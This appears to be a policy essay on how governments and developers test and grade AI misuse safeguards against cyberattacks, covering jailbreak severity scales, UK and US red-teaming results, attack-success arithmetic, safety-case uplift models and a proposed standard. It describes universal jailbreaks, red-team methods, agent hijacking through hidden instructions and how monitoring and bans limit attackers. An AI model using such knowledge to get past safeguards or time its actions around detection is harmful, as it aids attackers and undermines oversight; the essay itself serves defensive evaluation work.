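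Anthropic has set no deadline for confirming how severe a jailbreak is. In June, it spent about two weeks reviewing Amazon's report with the government and others. CNAS notes that Anthropic at first described the evidence against Fable 5 as only "verbal", which is not enough to score a jailbreak on four axes. If the same thing happened again, Anthropic could wait two weeks to act without breaking its promise to act immediately. The company did not say what it would do about a jailbreak while its severity was in doubt, how quickly it would fix a less severe one, or at what level it would withdraw a model.

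CNAS proposes that the government grade bypasses. CAISI and the NSA would receive reports, reproduce each attack and its variations, and test them on other companies' models. The result would not depend on a developer's own replication, and testing variations would address the officials' worry that Amazon had shown only part of what its technique could do.

Three of CNAS's axes roughly match Anthropic's. The fourth, depth, distinguishes a jailbreak that works for a single answer from one that lasts through a long conversation or a long task the model carries out by itself. AISI's early jailbreak of Fable 5 worked only for single answers, and extending it to multi-step tasks took days. The distinction is useful because an attacker who wants to take over a network usually needs more than one answer.

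CNAS also lists possible responses, in increasing order of severity:

1. Patch the jailbreak.
2. Correct the safeguards more broadly.
3. Restrict the model to users whose identity the developer has verified.
4. Cut off public access.

The government could also help likely targets to strengthen their defences. Lutnick's order in June led straight to the last of these steps. CNAS wants the response to match the risk, but does not specify which grade should lead to which step. Tom's Hardware does not report any level at which the Forum would withdraw a model.

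A severity grade alone cannot settle whether to withdraw a model, because the decision also depends on how long a fix will take. Two secret jailbreaks might both be graded CJS-4, and attackers might need about ten days to discover either one. If the developer can block one in two days, it can probably leave the model running and watch its traffic closely. If the other takes 60 days to block, attackers could have about seven weeks to use it, and the developer has a strong reason to restrict or withdraw the model. Anthropic lets assessors raise a jailbreak's level when no fix is near, but they cannot raise one already at the top of the scale.

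Instead of withdrawing the model, a developer could also block nearly all cybersecurity requests for a few days while it works on a fix, and leave the model available for everything else. Defenders would lose the model's help during that time, but most of Fable 5's customers would hardly notice. This would work only if the stricter blocking also stopped the jailbreak, which the developer would have to test first.

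The government could not have derived any of these decisions from Anthropic's draft. Anthropic has promised to report "significant" jailbreaks, but the draft does not even specify the CJS level at which a jailbreak becomes significant.

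## How government evaluators test safeguards

CNAS wants CAISI and the NSA to grade jailbreaks, which assumes government evaluators can measure how well a safeguard works. Most published government tests instead measure what a model can do.

A capability evaluation measures the most a model could do for an attacker, so testers often ask the developer for a version with its safeguards reduced or removed. Otherwise they might mistake a refusal for a lack of ability. In a safeguard evaluation, testers leave the safeguards on, pose as malicious customers, and record how much effort it takes to get harmful help.

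Suppose that, without safeguards, model A takes over a practice network in seven of ten attempts and model B in one of ten. Experts need three weeks to get past A's safeguards but only ten minutes to get past B's. For those three weeks, B is probably more useful to a criminal. An official who saw only the capability results would restrict A and leave B alone. With only the safeguard results, the official would not know how much more harm A could do once somebody got past its safeguards.

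The UK's AISI therefore separates the two kinds of result. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports AISI's warning that its capability results for GPT-5.5 may not reflect what ordinary users can get from the model.

Rushed capability and safeguard evaluations can both make a model look safer than it is. AISI once spent two weeks improving the tools and instructions it gave a leading model, which raised the model's score on a set of cyber tasks by nearly ten percentage points. A rushed capability evaluation would have missed that ability, and testers short of time may similarly miss a jailbreak that a patient attacker would find.

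### What CAISI tests and what it publishes

In May 2026 CAISI announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The agreements let it evaluate models before and after release, in classified facilities if necessary, with help from experts in other agencies. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. It said developers often supplied models with safeguards reduced or removed, so many of these evaluations were presumably capability evaluations.

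CAISI tests safeguards too. CyberScoop reported in 2025 that Anthropic had given US and UK government researchers access to its classifier system to look for jailbreaks. Anthropic later wrote that the two institutes' work had "materially improved" the security of its systems. In October 2026 CAISI helped write federal guidance on incidents during AI training and testing. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, the guidance draws on CAISI's experience securely testing frontier models "and their safeguards".

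CAISI does not appear to have published how many of its evaluations covered safeguards, how long its testers spent on them, or what they counted as a successful bypass. Anthropic is the only source for CAISI's view that Fable 5's safeguards were "extraordinarily strong" before and after the June fix.

Most of the results CAISI has published are not about safeguards against misuse. It evaluated the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. An earlier evaluation, which NIST (CAISI's parent agency) describes, found DeepSeek models more vulnerable than leading US models to agent hijacking, in which an outsider hides instructions in an email or web page so that an AI agent reading it will act against its user. That tests robustness to attacks on the user, whereas the worry in the Fable 5 case was that the user would be the attacker.

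DualChem, a benchmark from October 2026 that Scale AI developed with CAISI, comes closer to measuring misuse, although it covers chemistry. Its 600 questions could serve either a legitimate chemist or somebody making a weapon. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that Scale ran about 30 frontier models on it. The models answered most questions, even when they had identified them as potentially dual-use. Scale's researchers expected more refusals where the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such pattern.

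DualChem provides useful evidence about how models treat ambiguous questions. It does not show how hard the safeguards are to defeat, because nobody tried to defeat them. A model could refuse all the dangerous questions in DualChem and still answer them after a simple jailbreak.

CAISI has also become less open. According to Gizmodo, the Wall Street Journal reported in June, the week Anthropic released Fable 5, that a directive had restricted CAISI's public reports. CAISI still joined AISI in releasing a preliminary assessment of Kimi K3 in July. By August, members of Congress were asking why CAISI had stopped publishing its reports on AI systems, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026).

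The Associated Press described a small and unsettled organization in November. The administration had renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). One director lost the job within days of starting in April, and the next resigned after a few months. CAISSI's budget was $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's. Two former officials said the White House had recently asked CAISSI's staff to report informally to a White House office.

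Some people told the Associated Press that being closer to the president could bring CAISI more influence and money. Critics feared that officials would alter or suppress its findings. The Fable 5 case gives the critics some support, because CAISI's reported praise for the safeguards was hard to reconcile with its own department's decision to restrict the model. An evaluator may find it hard to publish results that contradict the decisions of officials it answers to.

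### The June executive order and its unpublished framework

President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 gave government testing a more formal role by asking developers to let the government examine their most advanced models for up to 30 days before release. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reports that the order stressed that cooperation was voluntary. The order did not require developers to get a licence.

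The order left the details to a framework, which the administration finished by its 1 August deadline. The framework applies to "covered frontier models", and classified benchmarks determine which models qualify. The thresholds are also classified, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026). A developer therefore cannot work out by itself whether its model is covered, but the framework gives it a process for settling this with the government. The framework also sets rules on confidentiality, intellectual property and the security of the models the developer hands over.

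Stanciuc (2026) explains in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* that the framework's tests are meant to measure offensive capability. They can identify models that deserve attention, but they cannot show whether those models' safeguards are good enough. Two models equally skilled at hacking would get the same result even if one had the best safeguards in the industry and the other had none.

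Evaluators may also test safeguards under the framework. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that people expected the framework to mirror the evaluations already under way, which had included some safeguard tests. The administration told companies at a briefing on 4 August that it would not publish the framework, so outsiders cannot check whether it does. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) adds that it was unclear who the "trusted partners" with early access to models would be, or whether they would include foreign governments.

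The White House's testing framework was still unpublished on 10 September. According to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, neither the government nor the companies have to release the results of a review or even disclose that one took place. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, volunteered that his company had submitted GPT-6 Astra for review and called the process "productive". OpenAI had said in August that government agencies would test the model's "capabilities". Neither statement makes clear whether the government tried to get past Astra's safeguards.

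The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued for the framework under the Freedom of Information Act. Marcus (2026) reports in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that the government released 132 pages in mid-September with nearly everything blacked out. The two sides reached an agreement that month. But the Office of the National Cyber Director later refused to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

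There are good reasons to keep some of this secret. A detailed account of a successful attack would help criminals. Test questions also lose their value once they circulate, because developers may train models on them, deliberately or not. Scale kept DualChem's questions private for this reason.

These reasons do not justify keeping the whole framework secret. Homeland Security Newswire's *The White House’s Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation* argues that the government could protect sensitive test details and still publish its definition of a covered model and its criteria for evaluating one. This seems right, because an attacker would learn little from a statement that safeguards must withstand a set number of days of expert attack, but every developer would know what to aim for.

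Secrecy may also discourage companies from joining a voluntary scheme. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* reports industry worries that firms that missed the briefing will not submit their models, because they know too little about what they would be agreeing to. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Semafor that the administration was building a "de facto licensing regime" behind closed doors. The order does not formally create one, but after the suspension of Fable 5, a developer might reasonably wonder what would happen if it declined to take part.

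### How the UK's AISI attacks safeguards

AISI has published much more about its methods. Its safeguard testers pose as attackers and try to get answers that the developer's own policies forbid. They usually have far more access than a real attacker would. When AISI tested the biological safeguards on GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent between May and August 2025, OpenAI gave its team:

- unreleased prototypes of the safeguards
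- versions of the models with some guardrails removed
- the internal policy on biological misuse, which sets out what the models should refuse
- the reasoning of the AI monitors that check conversations, so that the testers could see why a monitor had missed or caught something
- tests with particular safeguards switched off, so that they could probe the others separately

The team included specialists in biosecurity and in attacking AI systems. A version of the model with its guardrails removed is especially useful for judging whether an attack succeeded. A jailbroken model may answer a question badly, and testers can only tell how much the safeguards still limit its answers by comparing them with those of the version without guardrails.

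The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) looks mainly for universal jailbreaks. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, counts a jailbreak as successful only if the forbidden answers it extracts are nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards. AISI had met this demanding standard on every system it had tested.

It also records how long its experts needed. That figure is more informative than the bare fact that they succeeded, since they always did.

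| System | Type of misuse | Expert effort | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unnamed leading system, 2024–25 | Biological | 10 minutes | Universal jailbreak, using a publicly known weakness |
| Another leading system, released six months later | Biological | Over 7 hours | Universal jailbreak, which AISI had to develop itself |
| GPT-5.5, spring 2026 | Cyber | 6 hours | Universal jailbreak, including for tasks with several steps |
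| Fable 5, June 2026 | Cyber | Hours | Jailbreak for single questions, but not yet reliable for long attacks |

The roughly fortyfold increase between the first two systems shows that developers can make safeguards much stronger. AISI attributes the increase to extra layers of protection, such as real-time monitoring, and to faster fixes for known jailbreaks. It also expects a novice to need far longer than its experts did to develop an attack like the second one.

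The rows are hard to compare. Biological misuse was among the best-defended areas in 2025. *State of Jailbreaks* (2025), by Davies, who leads this work at AISI, gives figures of five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content. The six-hour figure for GPT-5.5 therefore suggests that cyber safeguards had improved by the following spring, though the ten-minute figure was not specifically for cyber requests.

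<br>

AISI also found large differences between companies. Some recent systems could be broken with basic jailbreaks that anyone could look up, while others took specialists many hours to break. Some systems answered certain malicious requests without a jailbreak. Davies estimated that open-weight models were about 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones.

More capable models were not noticeably safer. AISI compared models' scores on a difficult science test with how well they resisted attacks in a public competition. Capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097). Robustness seemed to depend on how much work a company had put into its defences. A regulator therefore cannot assume that the newest model has the best safeguards.

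AISI's figures also have limits. Its comparison of the first two systems measured only whether the model complied with a harmful request, not whether the answer was correct or a novice could have used it. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI supplied the malicious requests. AISI got the model to comply with all of them, which is convincing evidence of a weakness because OpenAI had said the model should refuse them. If AISI had failed, that would have been less convincing evidence that the safeguards work, since OpenAI might have overlooked the kinds of request they handle worst.

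The hours AISI's testers took to find a jailbreak don't predict how long criminals would take. A criminal might need longer, because the testers have inside knowledge and can work with enforcement switched off. But a criminal group can keep trying for months, and it only has to find a jailbreak that serves its own purpose.

### The European Commission's requests for information

The European Commission sent its first binding requests for information under the AI Act in late August 2026, including questions about security practices. Such a request gives the Commission the company's own account of its safeguards. It can reveal that a company never tested them, or that it released a model despite bad results, but it cannot show whether they work. To find out how long the safeguards withstand attack, the Commission would still have to attack them itself or hire somebody to do it, which the Act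 also allows.

### What a 1% success rate means

The effect of repeated attempts, already visible in Astra's refusal rate, remains large even for a safeguard that stops 99% of them.

If each attempt has a probability p of getting through, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt to get past a safeguard has an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has about a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of succeeding at least once. The chance passes 50% at 69 attempts.

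| Chance per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 63% | Almost 100% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |

Making a safeguard ten times stronger has about the same effect as limiting the attacker to a tenth as many attempts. By reducing attempts, monitoring and account bans can therefore add as much protection as a much better classifier.

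Suppose each blocked attempt has a 10% chance of getting the attacker's account banned. On any attempt, the attacker succeeds with a probability of 1%, loses the account with a probability of 9.9%, and otherwise tries again. Even with unlimited attempts, the chance of succeeding before the ban is 1 ÷ (1 + 9.9), or about 9%. But an attacker who can open ten accounts has about a 62% chance of succeeding. Bans work well only if new accounts are hard to get, which is one reason for developers to check their users' identity.

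Real attempts are not independent, so the formula can overstate the effect of repetition. It can also understate the effect, because attackers learn from refusals. Once somebody finds a universal jailbreak, the chance of success on the next request may jump from 1% to nearly 100%. The time it takes to find such a jailbreak is therefore a better measure of protection against a determined attacker than the average share of requests that the safeguards block.

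AISI can test with some enforcement switched off, as it did with OpenAI's models in 2025. The hours testers take to get past the safeguards in such a test don't reflect the protection that account bans would add. Evaluators would have to measure that protection in a second test, using ordinary accounts without warning the company's monitoring staff, and record how soon the staff noticed. No government appears to have published a test of this second kind.

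### What a failed attack can show

Government evaluators have little time with a model. AISI was still working on a stronger attack when Anthropic released Fable 5. The US framework gives evaluators up to 30 days to test safeguards and measure the model's capabilities. A 30-day test will probably miss a jailbreak that takes 40 days of expert work to find, but attackers can keep looking for as long as the model is on sale.

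Developers also change safeguards after evaluators test them. After AISI broke through GPT-5.5's safeguards, OpenAI updated them several times, but AISI could not verify how well the final version worked, according to The Decoder. The published result therefore describes safeguards that customers may never have encountered. AISI's June result for Fable 5 predates the classifier that Anthropic added before the model returned in July. An update may fix one jailbreak and leave others open, so evaluators have to retest after each important change.

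A test in which nobody finds a jailbreak is the hardest to interpret. A statistical rule of thumb is that if n independent attempts all fail, one can be about 95% confident that the true success rate is below 3 ÷ n. By January 2026, testers had made 198,000 attempts on one of Anthropic's defences without finding a universal jailbreak, according to CNAS (2026). Under the rule, the chance of finding one would be less than about 1 in 66,000 per attempt.

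That would be very reassuring if future attackers behaved like the testers. But the rule assumes that each new attempt resembles the old ones, so it doesn't apply to an attacker with a better method. In February 2026, a month after those results, AISI developed a new method of jailbreaking closed models. Developers and governments could not have learned from the 198,000 failures how their safeguards would perform against it.

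## What a reasonable standard would require

Suppose expert testers need 30 hours to get past a model's safeguards. The developer might call that a success, while a regulator might see a reason to withdraw the model, even though both accept the test result. To reach the same verdict on the same evidence, the developer, evaluator and regulator need to agree before the test on how many hours are enough and which attackers the safeguards have to stop. Several published proposals suggest how they could do this.

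### AISI's five steps

In February 2025 the UK's AISI published *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems*, with a template of questions for developers to answer. A shorter version, the UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, sets out five steps:

1. State the requirement. A usage policy might forbid customers to carry out malicious cyberattacks with the model. The developer turns this into a claim about its safeguards, namely that they must prevent customers from being able to do so. It also names the attackers it has in mind and any assumptions it makes.
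2. Describe the safeguards. System safeguards keep people who have access from getting harmful help. Access safeguards keep attackers out altogether. Maintenance safeguards keep the other two effective over time.
3. Gather evidence. This can include red-teaming of the whole system or of single parts, fixed sets of harmful requests, and automated attacks. Outsiders should either collect the evidence or check it.
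4. Plan regular reassessment, since new jailbreaks can weaken safeguards that were strong at release.
5. Justify the conclusion. The developer explains in writing why the evidence and the plan are sufficient, shows this to outside reviewers, and may publish a redacted version.

The later steps depend on how precisely the developer carries out the first. No current model could meet the requirement in AISI's example if "prevent" meant preventing misuse every time. A testable version might require that a criminal group with ordinary accounts and $50,000 be unable to get a working exploit for an unpatched flaw within 30 days. These figures are invented. A red team could try to prove such a claim wrong, which it could not do with a phrase as vague as "sufficiently minimized".

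The quality of the evidence also depends on who does the testing. The civil-liberties group CDT (2024) asked the US government to advise developers to include subject experts in their red teams, teach the teams common ways around safeguards, and let them work in realistic conditions. It also wanted developers to tell companies that build on their models how uncertain the results are.

AISI's fifth step doesn't specify how much evidence is sufficient. AISI addressed this a few months later in a post about its next paper, *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*. It argued that developers could make decisions about releasing a model transparent by setting thresholds for measured safeguard strength at each level of risk.

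### From red-team hours to an estimate of harm

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, describes two kinds of safety case for misuse. In an inability case, the developer argues that the model lacks the dangerous capability. If the model has that capability, the developer has to make the second kind of case, which argues that the safeguards reduce the risk enough. The developer of a model like Mythos 5 can only make the second kind.

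Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, made such an argument for a hypothetical developer. The argument's main claim is that the safeguarded model does not raise expected harm above a threshold. The developer breaks this into smaller claims that people can check separately, for instance that the testers are more skilled than the attackers and that the developer can fix a failure in time.

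The evidence starts with a set of harmful requests that represent the steps of an attack. Red-teamers try to get the model to answer them, in any order and any wording. Graders score each answer from 0 to 1, where 1 means it is as helpful as the answer the same model would give without safeguards. Each red-teamer's results are plotted as a curve of requests fulfilled against time spent.

Clymer and colleagues also account for bans, which AISI's published hours leave out. Real bans would interrupt the testing, so the developer only tells testers when it would have banned them and adds time to their score. A separate team works out how much time to add by trying to open new accounts despite the identity checks. Testers earn bonuses for success and own no shares in the developer. They can use anything an attacker could, including jailbreaks sold on black markets.

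The developer then feeds the curves into a model of uplift. In the notation of Clymer and colleagues, a user makes Q harmful requests per week when nothing blocks them, and needs E(r) extra weeks to get r requests past the safeguards. The chance of a successful attack with safeguards (p_post) relates to the chance without them (p_pre) as follows:

p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

With safeguards, attackers make the same progress but take longer. Suppose an attacker needs 100 answers from a model to have a 5% chance of success, and can use ten a week. Without safeguards, this takes ten weeks. If evading the safeguards adds 15 weeks, the attacker reaches 5% only after 25 weeks, and many will have given up by then. If the same attacker could have reached 5% in 25 weeks without any AI, the model with safeguards saves them no time.

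Experts convert these chances into expected harm by estimating how many people attempt an attack each year, how long they are willing to keep trying, and how much damage a successful attack does. The model's uplift is the expected harm with the safeguarded model minus the expected harm without any model.

After release, the developer keeps red-teaming and updates the estimate. If the estimate is on course to exceed the threshold, the developer has a month to strengthen the safeguards or, in an extreme case, restrict access. Clymer and colleagues call the one-month deadline arbitrary, but they tested it with a simulation in which a universal jailbreak suddenly makes the safeguards useless. With their example figures, the risk took three months to cross the threshold, because each attack takes a long time to carry out.

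### Why cyber is a harder case

This delay may not exist in cybersecurity. Clymer and colleagues wrote their formulas with pathogens in mind, and they assume a novice attacker who has less than $30,000 and spends more than two weeks on an attempt. An experienced intruder could use an exploit on the day the model writes it. The paper leaves such fast-moving harms as an open question.

It also concedes that representative requests are hard to write when many routes lead to harm. It suggests testing with tasks that are especially easy or close to harmless, on the theory that a safeguard that blocks these will also block worse ones. In cybersecurity, that would worsen the conflict with defenders. "Fix this code" is close to harmless, so a developer that used it as a test task would have to block it to pass.

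Developers have only partly adopted the method. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025), some had begun exploring documents modelled on safety cases and ways to estimate residual risk from safeguard tests. The drafts that Anthropic and the Forum published in 2026 cover only jailbreaks and grade how severe a single bypass is, rather than whether all the safeguards together are adequate.

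### NIST's unfinished guidance

*Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (AI 800-1, second public draft, 2025), from the US standards agency NIST, is the closest thing to official guidance, though it is voluntary. It advises developers to assess how much risk a model adds beyond that posed by the tools attackers already have. For each kind of attacker, it recommends that they describe the steps towards harm and how the model could help with each step. They then test the safeguards, estimate the remaining risk, and change or delay the release if that risk is too high.

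NIST also recommends a "margin of safety", an allowance in the risk estimate for what attackers will learn after release. NIST suggests making it larger when the harm would be more severe or the estimate is less certain. This margin is separate from the similarly named one for classifiers, which refers to the harmless requests they block.

In an appendix on cyber misuse, NIST explains that the usual formula for risk, impact multiplied by likelihood, works for a single disaster but not for ordinary break-ins, because nobody can estimate the likelihood of every one. NIST suggests starting with what a type of cybercrime already costs and estimating how much a model would add. A model could help attackers make more attempts or succeed more often, or let people carry out attacks they would otherwise lack the skills for.

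For example, suppose a model automates a task that takes up 20% of an attacker's time. Each attack then takes 80% as long, so the attacker can attempt 25% more of them (1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25). If that type of crime cost a hypothetical $400 million a year, the model would add $100 million. NIST warns that the real effect could be smaller, because the additional targets may be harder to break into, or larger, because easier attacks may attract more attackers.

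The draft seems to have stalled. NIST invited comments until 15 March 2025 (*Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*) and does not appear to have issued a final version. Digital Policy Alert's policy tracker lists the draft as in consultation and shows no step after March 2025 (*National Institute of Standards and Technology updated guidelines on managing misuse risk*). NIST has since worked on a Cyber AI Profile, but the themes reported from its workshops concern protecting AI systems and using AI for defence more than stopping customers from misusing a model (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2026, *Workshop Summary Report for "Cyber AI Profile"*).

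### An example with invented figures

A simple calculation shows what these methods require. All of the figures are invented.

Each year 1,000 people try to use a model for serious cyberattacks. The safeguards stop 95% of them, so 50 get past. The developer catches 80% of those before they do harm, which leaves 10. Each of the 10 causes 0.1 serious intrusions on average, and an intrusion costs $20 million:

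1,000 × 0.05 × 0.20 × 0.1 × $20 million = $20 million a year

But these people could have used public tools instead. If they would then have caused 0.08 intrusions each, the model is responsible only for the difference:

10 × (0.1 − 0.08) × $20 million = $4 million a year

The other 990 do not affect the result, assuming they turn to public tools and do the same harm anyway.

| Input | Value | How well a developer could know it |
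|---|---|---|
| Would-be attackers | 1,000 | A guess, since banned accounts reveal only the attackers it noticed |
| Share who get past the safeguards | 5% | Partly measurable: red-teaming shows how much effort it takes, but not how many attackers will make that effort |
| Share caught before doing harm | 80% | Partly measurable, by having testers pose as ordinary customers without warning the monitoring staff |
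| Intrusions per remaining attacker | 0.1 | Mostly a guess, with some help from trials and past cases |
| Loss per intrusion | $20 million | Past incidents give an average, but say little about rare disasters |
| Intrusions per attacker with public tools | 0.08 | Mostly a guess, and it changes as new tools appear |

The $4 million figure depends heavily on the difference between two guesses. The model's share would be $10 million if public tools would have yielded 0.05 intrusions instead of 0.08, and zero if they would have yielded 0.1. A trial could in principle measure the difference, but by a common statistical rule of thumb it would need about 3,300 people in each group to distinguish a rate of 8% from one of 10%, and RAND's trial had 157 participants in total.

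The calculation also assumes that the same people would attack with or without the model. If two of the ten would not have tried without it, all the harm those two do is due to the model, and its share rises from $4 million to $7.2 million. A rare disaster could matter even more. If the model raised the yearly chance of a $10 billion attack by a tenth of a percentage point, expected harm would rise by $10 million a year.

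Still, a developer can compare some improvements without guessing how many attackers there are. Catching 90% of the successful attackers instead of 80% would halve the harm, as would halving the share who get past the safeguards. But an estimate made before release can quickly become useless. If someone published a jailbreak that let half of all attackers through, the harm would rise tenfold.

Even if the $4 million figure were reliable, people deciding whether to release the model would still have to compare that figure with the good the model does, including helping defenders prevent intrusions, and with the harm from blocking those defenders.

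### The elements of a cyber standard

The proposals, together with the complaints that followed the suspension of Fable 5, suggest eight elements.

| Element | What the standard would specify |
|---|---|
| Named attackers | Whom the safeguards must stop, with what skills, money and access |
| Protected capabilities | Which kinds of help those attackers must not get |
| Required attacker effort | How long the safeguards must withstand skilled testers |
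| Ceiling on false blocks | How much legitimate security work the safeguards may block |
| Detection and repair times | How soon the developer must notice a bypass and how soon it must block it |
| Access tiers | What verified users may do, and who qualifies |
| Withdrawal | What evidence leads to restrictions, who decides, and how the model returns |
| Review | Which events require a new assessment |

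AISI and NIST both want developers to specify which kinds of attackers their safeguards should stop. NIST suggests grouping attackers by motive and sophistication, since a developer cannot predict what each one will do. The obstacle is mainly practical, because a standard that includes foreign intelligence services requires a red team about as good as an intelligence service, and few are. Limiting the standard to novices would leave out the people who could do the most with a jailbreak.

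Developers have gone furthest in listing protected capabilities. Anthropic publishes its categories, and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* derives its thresholds from the smallest set of capabilities a model would need to cause severe harm. Security professionals object to broad lists that include finding and fixing flaws. Anthropic's rule on finding vulnerabilities depends on what other models can find, so evaluators could apply it only if the standard named those models and gave a date.

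AISI already measures how much effort attackers need, and Anthropic expects its safeguards to withstand top experts for several days, which shows that a developer can state a target. But companies have a reason not to put a number in a binding document, since a regulator could then hire testers and prove a violation. Officials would also have to stop treating every bypass as a failure, because requiring safeguards to last a set number of days means accepting that they may fail after that.

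Defenders are the main supporters of a ceiling on false blocks. Developers have reason to resist one because it would limit their freedom to launch early with imprecise safeguards, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. Officials may resist one too, since the public is more likely to blame them for an attack than for many interrupted repairs. A ceiling on the average rate across all tasks would not protect defenders, so the standard would need separate ceilings for tasks such as patching and responding to attacks. The standard could let a developer exceed these ceilings for a few days while it fixes a serious bypass.

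Access tiers have wide support among developers, members of Congress and the administration. Fortune (2026) notes that the government's staged return of the two models mirrored Anthropic's original release, which began with an exclusive group. NIST's draft likewise suggests starting with a limited audience, such as security professionals who can fix flaws, before expanding access. The people left out, including independent researchers and foreign partners, object to how companies and governments choose who gets access. A standard could address some of their complaints by requiring published criteria and a right to appeal. It would also need a separate test of the safeguards for verified users, in which the attacker starts with a stolen account.

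Officials who thought Anthropic reacted too slowly in June have good reason to want deadlines for detection and repair. Anthropic has promised round-the-clock monitoring of reports but no deadline, and it can argue that nobody knows in advance how long a fix will take. NIST recommends that developers consider practising their response in drills, which would at least show how quickly they can realistically act. Deadlines do not help when a single answer is enough to do severe harm, so the standard would then have to require safeguards that take attackers more effort to bypass, or limit access to verified users.

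Members of both houses of Congress have asked for a trigger for withdrawing a model. Anthropic wants a "durable, transparent process" for government involvement in releases, with rules that apply equally to all frontier developers. The administration has kept its discretion. When it lifted the controls, Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", CyberScoop reported, but he gave no criteria for approval in the statement. Anthropic has not said at what severity it would withdraw a model either. A procedure would have to give the developer the evidence, set a time for independent testers to reproduce the bypass, and state what would end the restriction. It could allow a short emergency pause before testing is complete, but the pause would have to expire unless the testers confirmed the danger.

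The last element is review, which is needed because conditions change after release. Clymer and colleagues describe a safety case as an ongoing process rather than a one-time certification, and NIST advises developers to update their estimates when the wider world becomes more or less vulnerable. Frequent review is a burden on companies, which want assurance that a newly approved model will stay approved, and it is also hard for standards bodies. In May 2026 a NIST official acknowledged that the agency's standards cannot keep pace with technologies like AI, according to Washington Technology's *NIST aims for summer release of AI cyber guidelines* (2026). Reviewing after specific events, such as the release of a much stronger open-weight model or the discovery of a new jailbreaking method, would probably work better than reviewing on a fixed date. Each review should also consider the total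 rise in risk since a set baseline date, not only the risk the newest model adds.

### The objection that the numbers are false precision

A figure such as $4 million looks like a measurement even though much of it is guesswork. Clymer and colleagues call their uplift model a toy with highly uncertain parameters, and advise treating its results with caution when a decision depends on its details. A company could also choose convenient guesses and present the result as science.

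Making every guess cautious does not solve the problem. If an evaluator doubled each of the five inputs behind the $20 million in the example, the result would rise 32-fold, to $640 million, even though each change seemed modest. Clymer and colleagues worry that overly cautious estimates would be "crying wolf" and burden companies for no reason.

It would be better to base the pass mark on things that testers can measure, such as days of expert attack, false blocks and detection times, than on the final harm estimate. People would use that estimate, as a range, to argue about where to set the limits. They would still disagree about the guesses behind it, but they would know which guesses they disagreed about. Under such a standard, Anthropic and the White House could have argued in June about what public tools can do, which tests can help to answer, instead of whether the bypass was "serious".

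### The objection that a public standard helps attackers

Attackers could also read a public standard. If it listed protected capabilities, they would know which requests to disguise, and if it required developers to detect a bypass within 48 hours, they would know to finish before then. The objection is weaker for the list, because Anthropic has already published its list of blocked uses and anyone with an account can discover much of it by trying. It is stronger for detection times, which are harder to discover from outside and more useful to attackers.

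NIST proposes that developers share as much detail about their safeguards as they can without making the safeguards ineffective, and give the most sensitive material only to suitable recipients, such as national security authorities. The public version of a standard could therefore include the attackers it names, the effort that misuse must require, the limits on how often legitimate requests are blocked, and the procedure for withdrawal. Evaluators and regulators would also see the test requests, the classifier settings, the detection deadlines and the signs of misuse that monitors look for. Outsiders would have to trust the evaluators on those confidential details, but they could check whether the verdict followed from the published requirements.
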